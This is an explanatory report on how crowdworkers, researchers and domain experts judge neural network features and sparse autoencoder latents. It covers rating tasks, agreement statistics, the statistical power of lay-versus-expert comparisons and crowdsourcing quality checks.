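# Domain Experts, Crowdworkers and Researchers as Judges of Neural Network Features

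## What feature raters are asked to do and who they are

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers stand for. To find out, researchers often pick one part of the network, collect the inputs on which its activation is highest, and ask a person what those inputs have in common. That person may be a crowdworker paid to do short tasks online, one of the researchers who ran the study, or a specialist in the subject, such as a physician for a medical imaging network.

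### Units, features and latents

A unit is a neuron or channel in a network whose response researchers can measure. A channel is a set of neurons in an image network that apply the same filter at every position in the picture. A feature is a pattern in the input that some part of the network responds to, such as curved edges or plural nouns. Units and features do not correspond one to one. Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, so a person who looks at the inputs that activate such a neuron finds no single theme.

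A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate the patterns in a model's activations. It learns to rewrite the activations as a few active components from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. One dictionary used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) has about 131,000 components, with fewer than 60 active at a time. A single component is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but the distinction is useful because a latent may not match any meaningful pattern.

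The activating examples for one latent from that study include "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "We needed to go back". Most English speakers will see the idea of going back in these without training. A language model wrote a wordier label for the latent, beginning with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

Raters usually work from the top activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which the unit or latent responds most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on these examples were concise and specific but missed much of what activated the latent more weakly. For image networks, researchers may also show a feature visualization, a synthetic image that an algorithm adjusts until it activates the unit strongly.

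### Five jobs for raters

What a rater's answer is worth depends first on whether the network supplies an answer to mark it against.

| Job | What the rater sees | What counts as correct | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Reference inputs for a unit, and two new inputs | The new input with the higher measured activation | 50% |
| Intruder detection | Several inputs that activate a latent and one that does not, in random order | The input that does not activate it | 20% with five inputs, 16.7% with six |
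| Rating interpretability | Activating examples, sometimes with data on the model's output | No correct answer | None |
| Writing a label | Activating examples | No answer key, though later tests can refute a label | None |
| Judging a given label | A label and one or more inputs | No correct answer if the rater grades the fit; the measured activation if the rater predicts it | None for grades; 50% for yes/no predictions when half the inputs activate the latent |

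The forced-choice task comes from experiments on image networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed each participant reference images that activate a channel very strongly or very weakly, with two new photographs between them. The participant had to pick the photograph that also activates the channel strongly and rate their confidence from one to three, and was then told the right answer. The new photographs came from the two extremes of the activation range, so scores on this test are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

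Raters do not need to know what a neural network is to take part. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) asked them which of two sets of nine reference images fit a photograph better. The instructions in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) referred only to images that a machine "favored".

Intruder detection is older than SAEs. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) to test topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. Raters saw six words, five from one theme and one from elsewhere, and were asked to pick the one that didn't belong. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, almost everyone picks apple. If the theme is incoherent, people pick more or less at random.

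In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) apply intruder detection to latents. Raters see five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and try to find the one that does not. The words that activate the latent are highlighted, and random words are highlighted in the intruder so that a lack of highlights does not give it away. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell activating from non-activating text, whether or not any phrase sums up the difference. This definition supports using both forced choice and intruder detection, since neither requires raters to put the difference into words. However, a right answer is little evidence of how the rater reached it. A rater who spots the intruder by its topic is marked correct even if the latent responds to grammar.

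Guessing also inflates scores by different amounts. Suppose a rater knows the answer on half the trials and guesses evenly on the rest. The rater would score 75% in a two-way forced choice, 60% with five passages and 58% with six words, so percentages from different tasks can't be compared directly. Beating chance is also a weak standard. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE study of a network that predicts protein structure, counted a latent as interpretable only at 50% correct or better in a five-way intruder task. A looser rule, accepting any score that beats guessing at the usual 5% significance level, would have passed 61 of the study's 141 latents. If all 141 had been meaningless, about seven would still have passed by luck.

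In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors together looked at the top 20 examples for each of 30 random latents per SAE and decided whether each latent had a clear explanation. They expected to have confidently explained some latents that actually respond to several things, and to have missed some abstract patterns. But the procedure could not show which ratings were wrong. If a rater had said yes every time, the result would have been that every latent is interpretable. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) acknowledges that the field has no consensus on how to measure interpretability. Its raters saw latents in random order without knowing which type of SAE each came from. This blinding keeps a preference for one method from biasing the comparison, but it doesn't ensure that individual ratings are correct.

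Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat a written label for a latent as a testable hypothesis about its behavior. On their scale, a label has weak support if it rests only on selected activating examples, moderate support if it predicts activation on unseen text, and stronger support if it holds up on near misses, which are texts that resemble the pattern but should leave the latent inactive. Such tests matter because raters can mislabel a latent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) asked raters for a description and a score from 0 to 100, and reports that the raters often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. Spurious coherence, an apparent theme among the examples that is not what the latent responds to, can also mislead them.

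Raters judge someone else's label in two ways that are easy to confuse. Paulo and colleagues asked people for their opinion of how well a label fit, with four options ranging from "not related to the text" to a full description of what activated the latent. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators with high-school-level English each made 450 predictions of activations. These predictions test whether the label works as a sorting rule, because each one can be checked against a measurement of the latent.

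### Crowdworkers, method experts and domain experts

A crowdworker does short paid tasks through an online platform and usually has no relevant training. A method expert knows neural networks or interpretability tools and is often an author of the study. A domain expert is trained in the subject of the model's data. Examples are a physician for X-rays, a biologist for proteins, and a programmer for code.

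These groups have different kinds of expertise. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to ranking everyone on one scale from novice to expert. Their framework separates knowledge of machine learning, the data domain and the wider social setting, and divides each into textbook theory, skill with tools and personal experience. An interpretability researcher who has read thousands of latents may know no more biology than a crowdworker, while a biologist who easily recognizes a protein family may not know that a latent can respond to two unrelated things.

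The labels "expert" and "crowdworker" can both mislead. The experts in the experiments of Borowski and colleagues qualified because they were familiar with feature visualization, or at least with the type of image network under study. They were method experts, with no obvious advantage over anyone else in subject knowledge when the photographs showed everyday objects. The raters whom *Sparse Feature Circuits* calls crowdworkers came from a Slack group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they also count as method experts here. The paper acknowledges that a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

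Subject knowledge matters even in tasks built for the general public. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their texts because early versions of the task demanded too much encyclopedic knowledge. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, kept named entities and asked crowdworkers on each trial whether they knew the words. One theme was spore, basidia, spores, mycologist and hyphae. A mushroom specialist would easily see that these words belong together, but a worker who doesn't know the word "hyphae" may pick it as the intruder, making the theme look incoherent when the gap is in the worker's vocabulary. On a task with a correct answer, a low score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the problem lies with the latent or the rater.

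### Agreement and accuracy

Where a job has no answer key, researchers usually report how often raters agree. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who say yes most of the time will coincide often without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts that share:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two raters each say whether 100 latents have a clear meaning. Both say yes to 70 and both say no to 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater saying yes to 10 of them. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater has said yes 80 times, so if they had answered at random at that rate, both would say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would say no with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa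 is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each rater had said yes to only half of the latents, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Lower raw agreement can come with a higher kappa. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two SAE researchers judged 40 latents without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on whether an explanation was plausible enough to pass for 92.5% of latents, with a kappa of 0.826. When they chose among three labels for how a latent's inputs relate to its effect on the model's output, they agreed on 70%, with a kappa of 0.576. That percentage is lower than in the worked example, but the kappa is much higher because the published numbers imply chance agreement of only about 0.29.

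Weighted kappa suits graded ratings because it penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who rated the same question twice gave the same mark 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Only five questions were repeated, but the result shows that the same person can rate the same item differently.

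Some papers count ratings within one point of each other as agreement, which can overstate how much raters agree. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that nine evaluators landed within a point of each other 78% of the time and matched exactly 32% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was about zero. Two people marking at random among three neighboring points would land within a point 78% of the time and match exactly 33% of the time, so the within-one figure is no evidence of shared judgment. The paper's explanation, which may be right, is that evaluators with different expertise used the scale differently.

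Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. In the study by Chang and colleagues, one theme contained the words "committee," "legislation," "proposal," "republican" and "taxis." Seven of eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, but the answer key marked them wrong because the model had put "taxis" in the theme and the planted word was a different one. Their choice made sense given the ordinary meanings of the words, but the test measures whether raters' choices match the model's grouping.

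Two raters who each get 90% of forced-choice trials right must agree on at least 80% of them, but two raters who agree on every trial may both be wrong on every trial. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. If each of the 100 latents above had a true yes or no, the 20 splits would mean at least 20 errors between the two raters. Both raters could still be wrong on any of the 80 latents they agreed on, particularly when they have looked at the same top examples and both tend to read for topic before grammar.

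## Experiments giving laypeople and neural-network experts the same task

Borowski and colleagues ran what they believed was the first experiment comparing laypeople with neural-network experts on a method for explaining networks. They expected the two groups to perform differently but found no significant difference. Researchers have since cited that result to support recruiting crowdworkers. How well it supports this depends on how large a difference the experiment could have detected with 23 people in a laboratory, and on what kind of expertise it tested.

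### Laypeople and experts in the laboratory

The network was InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by what they show. Each unit was a channel (a "feature map" in the paper), and its activation for an image was the average over all positions.

To prepare a trial, the team ran 50,000 photographs through the network and ranked them by how strongly they activated one channel. The screen showed photographs from the top of the ranking on the right and photographs from the bottom on the left, with up to nine on each side. Participants had unlimited time to choose between two photographs in the middle, one from each end of the ranking. In the synthetic condition, feature visualizations replaced the photographs at the sides but not the two in the middle.

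Experiment I had ten expert participants and used 45 channels. The team drew 36 of the channels at random and picked the other nine because they looked interpretable. Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In trials they got right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images than with synthetic ones.

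Experiment II added laypeople. Thirteen of them and ten experts each completed 160 main trials on 80 channels, 20 of which had already appeared in Experiment I. Laypeople and experts saw the same images, so neither group had an easier set. The team varied the number of reference images (one or nine) and whether weakly activating images were shown alongside the strongly activating ones. With a single strongly activating image, participants averaged 73% for natural references and 64% for synthetic ones. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they averaged 91% and 72%.

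To count as an expert, a participant needed only to know convolutional networks, the family of image networks that includes InceptionV1. Borowski and colleagues sorted the experts into three levels: those who knew such networks but not feature visualization, those who had heard or read about feature visualization, and those who had used it. Some experts were computational neuroscientists, who might have had an advantage because their field also searches for the images that most excite a neuron, but they showed none.

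Performance didn't rise steadily with level of expertise either. With synthetic images, scores fell with expertise in Experiment I but rose with it in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so the reversal may just be noise.

The comparison between laypeople and experts gave F(1,21) = 0.6 and p = .44. If the groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance in 44% of such experiments. Borowski and colleagues also found no sign that experts gained more than laypeople from one type of reference image (p = .53). Familiarity with the method, if it helps at all, should help most with feature visualizations, which are strange-looking pictures that most of the experts had seen before and most laypeople presumably had not.

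Two parts of the procedure may have narrowed any gap between experts and laypeople. The first author explained the task to each participant in person, and for laypeople replaced the technical terms with the "favorite images" of a "computer program", so experts gained no advantage from knowing the vocabulary. Participants also got feedback after every trial and could learn from it. Lay participants in particular said that it helped them find new strategies, so a gap in the first few trials could have closed by the end. Neither part is a flaw in an experiment meant to measure people's best performance, but a rater who reads activating examples for a new latent usually gets no feedback.

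### Subjective ratings

Before the main trials, each participant saw three channels and rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the natural ones, on a slider from −100 to +100. The average was near zero, but some people found the images intuitive while others found the same images close to meaningless. This disagreement arose even though the three channels came from a set that earlier researchers had chosen as easy to interpret. Participants in Experiment II rated the channels again after the main trials, and the average rose significantly for only one of the three.

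All ten raters in Experiment I were experts, so familiarity with networks had not given them a shared sense of what a good feature visualization looks like. In later interviews, four participants said they trusted their first gut feeling about the synthetic images more than further thought, and a few found the images exhausting to understand. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had picked the right photograph and could not say how they had done it. Accuracy in this task is evidently different from a feeling of understanding, and the experiment compares laypeople and experts mainly on accuracy.

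### How large a difference could 23 people have revealed?

A nonsignificant result can mean that two groups are alike or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. The size of the groups shows which differences the experiment could have detected.

Suppose a researcher compares the average scores of 10 and 13 people with an ordinary two-sided t-test at the 5% level. The standard error of the difference is √(1/10 + 1/13) = 0.42 times the standard deviation between participants. With 21 degrees of freedom, an observed gap has to exceed 2.08 times that error, or 0.87 standard deviations, to be significant. For the test to detect a true gap 80% of the time, the usual target, the gap has to be about 1.24 standard deviations.

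The published results allow a rough conversion to percentage points. The paper's error bars extend two standard errors on each side. With nine images per side, the scores were 91 ± 3 for natural and 72 ± 4 for synthetic references, which gives standard errors of 1.5 and 2 points. Multiplying these by √23 gives standard deviations between participants of about 7.2 and 9.6 points.

| True gap between the groups, in standard deviations | In points, natural images | In points, synthetic images | Chance of a significant result |
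|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 62% |
| 1.24 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 93% |

Given these numbers, if experts had been five points better than laypeople with synthetic images, the experiment would have failed to detect the difference about four times out of five.

The table somewhat understates the power of the test that Borowski and colleagues ran. It uses scores from only 20 trials per person, which vary a lot by chance. A person who gets 91% right in the long run will vary by 6.4 points from one set of 20 trials to the next, which is most of the 7.2 points seen between people. The published test pooled all 160 trials, so chance would contribute only 3.4 points at an average accuracy of about 75%. The pooled test had 80% power to detect a gap of about 4 points if people hardly differ in underlying skill, but that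 gap could be as large as 10 points if they differ a good deal.

The F value corresponds to an observed difference of about a third of a standard deviation in favor of the higher-scoring group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 standard deviations in that group's favor to about half a standard deviation in the other's. Evidence that the groups are equal would require an interval that excludes every gap large enough to matter, and this one is too wide for most purposes. It does exclude a very large effect. Switching from synthetic to natural images raised scores by 19 points in the nine-image condition. If knowing about networks had raised scores by a similar amount, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

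The same paper illustrates how a small sample can hide an effect. In Experiment I, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between hand-picked and randomly drawn channels for natural images (p = .59) or synthetic images (p = .18), but the difference was significant when they pooled the two conditions (p = .035). They concluded cautiously that hand-picking may have a small effect. The same caution applies to the difference between laypeople and experts.

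Borowski and colleagues concluded that future studies may not need selected experts and could use larger groups of laypeople. That is reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether natural images work better than synthetic ones, and both groups gave the same answer by a wide margin. A study can rank two methods correctly even if all its raters score a few points lower than they could, provided that the loss is similar for both methods. A researcher testing whether one particular latent means something has less room for error.

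### The occlusion experiment

Much of the same team then gave crowdworkers a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether reference images help people predict how a unit's activation changes when someone alters the input. A person who understands that a unit responds to dog faces should expect its activation to fall when a patch covers the dog's face and to stay about the same when the patch covers the grass.

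The team took photographs that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and slid a plain square over each, with sides 40% as long as the picture's. They kept two copies of each photograph, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. The main trials covered 18 units and, unlike the laboratory task, gave no feedback.

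There were five conditions, each with 50 workers from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk:

- nine synthetic images
- nine natural images
- a mixture of five natural and four synthetic images
- natural images blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no reference images

The rules for excluding workers were set before data collection. Workers had to answer a whole block of practice trials correctly within five attempts (except in the condition without references) and get at least two of three obvious check trials right. The rules also excluded anyone who always clicked the same side, rushed the instructions, or took an implausibly short or long time overall. After exclusions, 250 of the 323 workers remained.

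The remaining workers averaged between 66% and 68% with any kind of reference image, compared with 60% with none. The images therefore helped a little, but the kind of image made almost no difference.

Some simple rules that use no reference images did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object was right about 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy in which the square covers a plainer area. For the first rule, three authors marked the main object in each photograph, and 63% is the average of their separate scores. When the majority of the three decided instead, the rule reached 70%, above the workers' average in every condition. Someone who has learned nothing about the unit could therefore score in the high sixties by assuming that networks respond to objects.

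Agreement between raters was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at most 0.40 for any pairing of workers with each other or with one of the simple rules. Workers agreed most with a rule based on a model of where people look in a picture, which suggests many chose by what stood out. They agreed with each other less on synthetic references than on natural ones.

The experts in this experiment were the two first authors, who answered every trial in all five conditions and scored only 1 to 6% higher than the crowdworkers. Zimmermann and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what people can do in the task, and almost everything about the comparison favored the two experts. They had designed the task, certainly tried hard, and had marked the main objects in the photographs beforehand. They also saw the same images repeatedly because they went through the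 conditions one after another. Their small lead therefore reflects practice, motivation and familiarity with the pictures as well as knowledge of networks.

Even the lead is uncertain. The average of two people answering 180 trials each in a condition has a standard error of at least 2.4 points, so a difference of a few points could be luck. Two people are also too few to represent a profession, however many trials they complete.

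The experiment is some evidence that the crowd's low scores did not come from carelessness, since motivated people who understood the task perfectly hardly did better. It is weaker evidence that expertise makes no difference to reading units. The nine reference images add only about seven points to the score, so they contain little information that an expert could use better than anyone else. The laboratory task had the opposite problem with natural images, because participants already averaged 91%, which left little room for experts to score higher. The synthetic images in the laboratory, where participants averaged 72%, left the most room for an expert advantage of any condition in the two papers, but that comparison included only 23 people.

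### The same trials on a crowdsourcing platform

Before giving crowdworkers the occlusion task, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their main laboratory comparison online. This time they calculated in advance how many people they needed. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one, and assuming that crowdworkers would give noisier answers, they needed 130 workers per condition. The workers scored 84% with natural images and 65% with synthetic ones, so natural images were also more helpful online.

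The ten experts in Experiment I scored 92% and 82%, which is 8 and 17 points higher than these scores. The comparison is indirect, and too much else differed between the experiments to attribute the gap to expertise. The online version used units from only one type of channel, and each worker answered nine main trials, whereas the experts answered 45 with each kind of reference image. The experts also worked in a darkened room with an experimenter who had made sure they understood the task.

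The 23 participants in Experiment II scored 72% with nine synthetic images per side, ten points below the experts of Experiment I in the same arrangement. Expertise is probably not the main reason for the difference. If the ten experts in Experiment II had also scored 82%, the thirteen laypeople would have had to average about 64% to bring the total down to 72%. That 18-point gap is nearly two standard deviations, and a test with these group sizes would rarely miss it. More likely, the 60 channels new to Experiment II were harder on average. Because channels can differ this much in difficulty, it is risky to compare an expert score from one study with a lay score from another.

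### Everyday images make everyone a domain expert

The most important limit of both experiments is that, in the terms Suresh and colleagues use, they varied knowledge of machine learning but held knowledge of the data roughly constant, at a high level. The photographs showed animals, food, vehicles and other things that every adult can recognize, so the laypeople were already domain experts on these images.

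It is hard to see how knowledge of networks could have helped. In a plain-language summary, Borowski and colleagues explain that participants essentially had to choose which of the two central images looked more like the ones on the right. Knowing how a convolutional network works doesn't help someone see that nine photographs all contain dogs. The channels that all participants got right tended to separate familiar things, such as dogs from humans or food from cats, or simple shapes, such as round from angular. The hard channels had very diverse reference images or a common element that matched no ordinary human concept, and experts had no special knowledge to help with those either.

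Participants didn't need to work out what the channel responds to. Some told Borowski and colleagues that when one of the two central photographs clearly belonged with the weakly activating images, they chose the other. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a related shortcut. If a unit responds to fish scales, the images that activate it most will show fish and those that activate it least may show dogs, so a participant can pick the fish without noticing the scales. In such cases, recognizing everyday categories is enough to score well, and laypeople and network experts can both do that.

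To reduce this problem, Colin and colleagues replaced the weakly activating images with others from the same or similar ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. Scores should have dropped sharply if participants had relied on matching categories. For single neurons in the network they studied, average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.2%, with different online participants in each experiment. For components of a learned dictionary, which are similar in purpose to the latents of an SAE, it rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. People can apparently do the task without the easiest shortcut, although Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked. Either way, the task still depends on seeing a visual similarity in ordinary photographs, which again does not require knowing how a network works.

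Suppose a network is trained on chest X-rays, and one of its units responds to a faint line at the edge of a lung. A layperson may match the images by overall brightness or the patient's position and never notice the line, which radiologists spend years learning to see. Laypeople may do even worse with proteins, because a sequence of amino acids looks like a string of letters to anyone who doesn't know what the letters do. The result from everyday photographs gives no reason to expect laypeople or neural-network experts to do as well as domain experts on X-rays or proteins.

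Laypeople will not necessarily fail on specialist images. In a forced-choice task, participants have to match images, not name what they show, and some units in a medical network may respond to a texture or a bright edge that anybody can match. The need for a specialist could therefore vary between units in the same network. An experiment could test this by giving laypeople, network experts and specialists the same trials, half with everyday photographs and half with specialist images. If subject knowledge is what matters, the specialists should do better than the other groups only on the specialist images.

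Even with ordinary photographs, the finding about matching may not carry over to judging labels. A worker can match two photographs of the same unusual bird without knowing its name, but needs to know the name to judge whether it is a correct description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), in which Mechanical Turk workers evaluated written descriptions of units in ImageNet networks, warns that such workers may favor simple descriptions over complex ones that require domain knowledge.

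### Later studies with mixed groups

No study up to late 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of laypeople and network experts on individual units with more participants, or made it on SAE latents. The online replication compared the image types again, but not laypeople with experts. Zimmermann and colleagues instead cite the original null result as further support for using a crowdsourcing platform.

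Two later studies come close to comparing how well laypeople and experts interpret a single unit. In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) surveyed 50 people, split into laypeople and people who know AI. The participants judged images that a generative model had made to represent concepts behind a classifier's decision, such as stripes for the class "zebra". These images explain what matters for a whole class, so the survey does not test how well either group interprets a single unit.

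The tasks in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) are closer to this report's subject. Its 72 participants each answered 18 questions about concepts that networks had learned without human labels. They picked an image that fits a concept, found an intruder among images of one concept, or named a set of images. The study recorded five levels of expertise among participants but pooled everyone in its published comparison of two methods. People found the right intruder up to 25% more often with the paper's method than with an earlier one. A breakdown by expertise would have required no extra data, although five levels among 72 people would again have left small groups.

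Such comparisons are rare partly because experts are hard to recruit. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which includes a user study of neuron explanations, describes the chance of finding real explainability specialists through a crowdsourcing platform as negligible, because so few exist worldwide. Most participants in its study were somewhat familiar with AI but probably had no deep knowledge of explanation methods. A study that sorts online participants by self-reported experience may therefore compare laypeople with people who know only slightly more.

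A study needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between laypeople and experts. Researchers can recruit 64 laypeople through a crowdsourcing platform in an afternoon, but 64 people who have worked with feature visualization or SAEs would be a noticeable share of a small field, and many of them would know the researchers running the study or the method being tested.

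## What crowdsourced studies measure and how they handle noisy ratings

Researchers can recruit hundreds or thousands of crowdworkers, enough to compare whole networks or explanation methods. They have run the large studies without a matching group of experts, so the scores measure only what laypeople can see in a unit, and specialists might see more.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had crowdworkers name what the units in a scene-recognition network responded to. Many units detected objects, although the network had not been trained to recognize them. The larger studies that followed mostly used tasks with known correct answers.

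### Larger networks are no easier to read

For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, more than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers answered forced-choice trials on 767 units from nine image networks. Thirty workers saw each unit. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images.

Workers scored about 80% on all the networks when the reference images were photographs. Neither more parameters nor more training data raised the scores. Two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network used in the laboratory experiments.

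The 80% applies only to photographs from the two ends of a unit's activation range. The researchers repeated the experiment on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores with natural reference images dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic ones fell almost to chance.

It is unknown how experts would have done on these harder trials. A unit's weaker activations may follow no pattern that a person could see, or they may follow one that takes training to see, such as the markings that separate two similar birds. This affects the comparison between networks only if some networks have more units whose patterns take training to see, which an experiment with laypeople alone can't rule out.

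### A shortcut in the test images

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used crowdworkers to test MACO, a new way of making feature visualizations. Any image can be rebuilt from waves of different frequencies, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). People recognize objects mostly from the phases, so MACO holds the magnitudes at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the phases. This avoids much of the fine-grained clutter that spoils older visualizations of large networks.

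The 191 participants came from Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and did a version of the occlusion task, choosing between two copies of a photograph with a square over different parts. All units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as "broccoli" or "peacock". There were four conditions:

- visualizations made with an older method
- MACO images with a mask that fades out unimportant areas
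- MACO images without the mask
- no visualizations

Everyone answered 57 trials, covering 19 classes in each of three networks.

Fel and colleagues first ran a pilot with 42 people, placing the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had done in 2021. Participants without any visualizations got 83% right, so visualizations could add at most 17 percentage points. The square that left the activation high often covered only background, so people could choose the copy in which the object was still visible. For the main study, the team moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

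In the main study, Fel and colleagues found that masked MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a right answer compared with no images, and unmasked ones multiplied the odds by 2.5. Someone who gets 60% right without images would get about 75% right with masked images and 79% with unmasked ones. The older visualizations gave no significant improvement over no images.

Experts would probably have scored well in the pilot too. Without a control group, the researchers could have mistaken those scores for evidence that the experts understood the units. Subject knowledge may start to matter once the shortcut is removed. The 19 classes included the Kerry Blue Terrier, the Giant Schnauzer and the ringlet, a butterfly. A dog breeder might know which part of a terrier distinguishes its breed, and so which square should lower the activation more, but no group of such experts took part.

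### What quality checks remove

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed sum per task, so they gain by finishing quickly, and researchers have to screen their answers. The main rules in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* were these:

| Check | Rule | Who it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Work history | At least 2,000 accepted tasks and a 99% approval rate | New or careless workers |
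| Practice trials | All correct within three attempts | People who misunderstood the task |
| Catch trials | At least four of five obvious trials correct | People who click without looking |
| Time | At least 15 seconds on the instructions, and 135 to 2,500 seconds overall | People who rushed or wandered off |
| Position | The same position in no more than 90% of trials | People who always click in one place |

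The team collected 133,310 trials and rejected 57,310 of them. They rejected about 10,600 of these only because the worker had taken part before. The other rejections make up 35% of all trials collected.

These checks catch random clicking well. A random clicker has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five catch trials right and a 9% chance of getting five practice trials right within three attempts, so fewer than 2% would pass both.

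Fel and colleagues used a different rule. They removed 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which on 57 trials means 21 or fewer correct answers. If all 191 participants had guessed, only about six would have scored that low, so most of the 17 had probably misread the question and kept choosing the wrong copy. Someone who answered at random would most likely have stayed in the data.

None of these rules removes people who lack subject knowledge. Researchers make catch trials obvious on purpose, so a careful worker who knows nothing about butterflies passes all of them. A 99% approval rate means that earlier clients accepted the worker's work, which was probably on other subjects. Researchers could write catch trials that only an entomologist would pass, but almost every worker would fail them. It is cheaper to ask workers whether they know the relevant terms, as Hoyle and colleagues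 did for topic words. If workers answer honestly, this at least shows which terms they don't know.

### Testing a description beyond the top examples

Forced-choice scores measure whether people can see a pattern in a unit's activations, but they don't test a written description of it. Researchers who evaluate descriptions usually show workers the top activating examples and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. A description can score well even if it also fits thousands of inputs that don't activate the unit.

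Suppose a unit activates on 100 of 50,000 photographs, and all 100 show mountain goats. Workers who see only those 100 could accept "animal" as readily as "mountain goat". But if 20,000 of the 50,000 photographs show animals, "animal" wrongly predicts activation on 19,900 of them. A label can also be too narrow. If a unit responds most strongly to trains and more weakly to insects, "train" would fit every top example but omit the response to insects.

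*Beyond Top Activations* replaces this test with the correlation, across the whole dataset, between the unit's activation and the presence of the thing described. In the example, if activation is either on or off, "animal" has a correlation of 0.05 with the unit. If 150 photographs show a mountain goat, "mountain goat" has a correlation of 0.82.

The workers see a description and 15 images, and select the images that show the thing described. They don't see the unit's activations, which a computer later compares with their answers. They also don't see reference images, so if the description is "ibex", they need to already know what an ibex looks like.

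### Choosing which images to label

Labeling all 50,000 images for one description costs about $600 with three workers per image. A small random sample would cost less but would usually be useless, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which means drawing informative images more often and then correcting for having done so. The correlation is an average over all images of one product:

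standardized activation × standardized presence of the concept

"Standardized" means that the average has been subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. Images for which this product is large, positive or negative, contribute most to the correlation, so the ideal sample draws each image in proportion to the size of its product. Nobody knows which images show the concept before the workers have labeled them. The researchers get a first guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They then mix the guided choice with an even one:

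chance of drawing an image = 0.8 × chance guided by SigLIP + 0.2 × equal chance for all images

The uniform part of the sampling gives every image a chance of being selected, including those that SigLIP misjudges. Each sampled image then gets a weight equal to its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of being selected.

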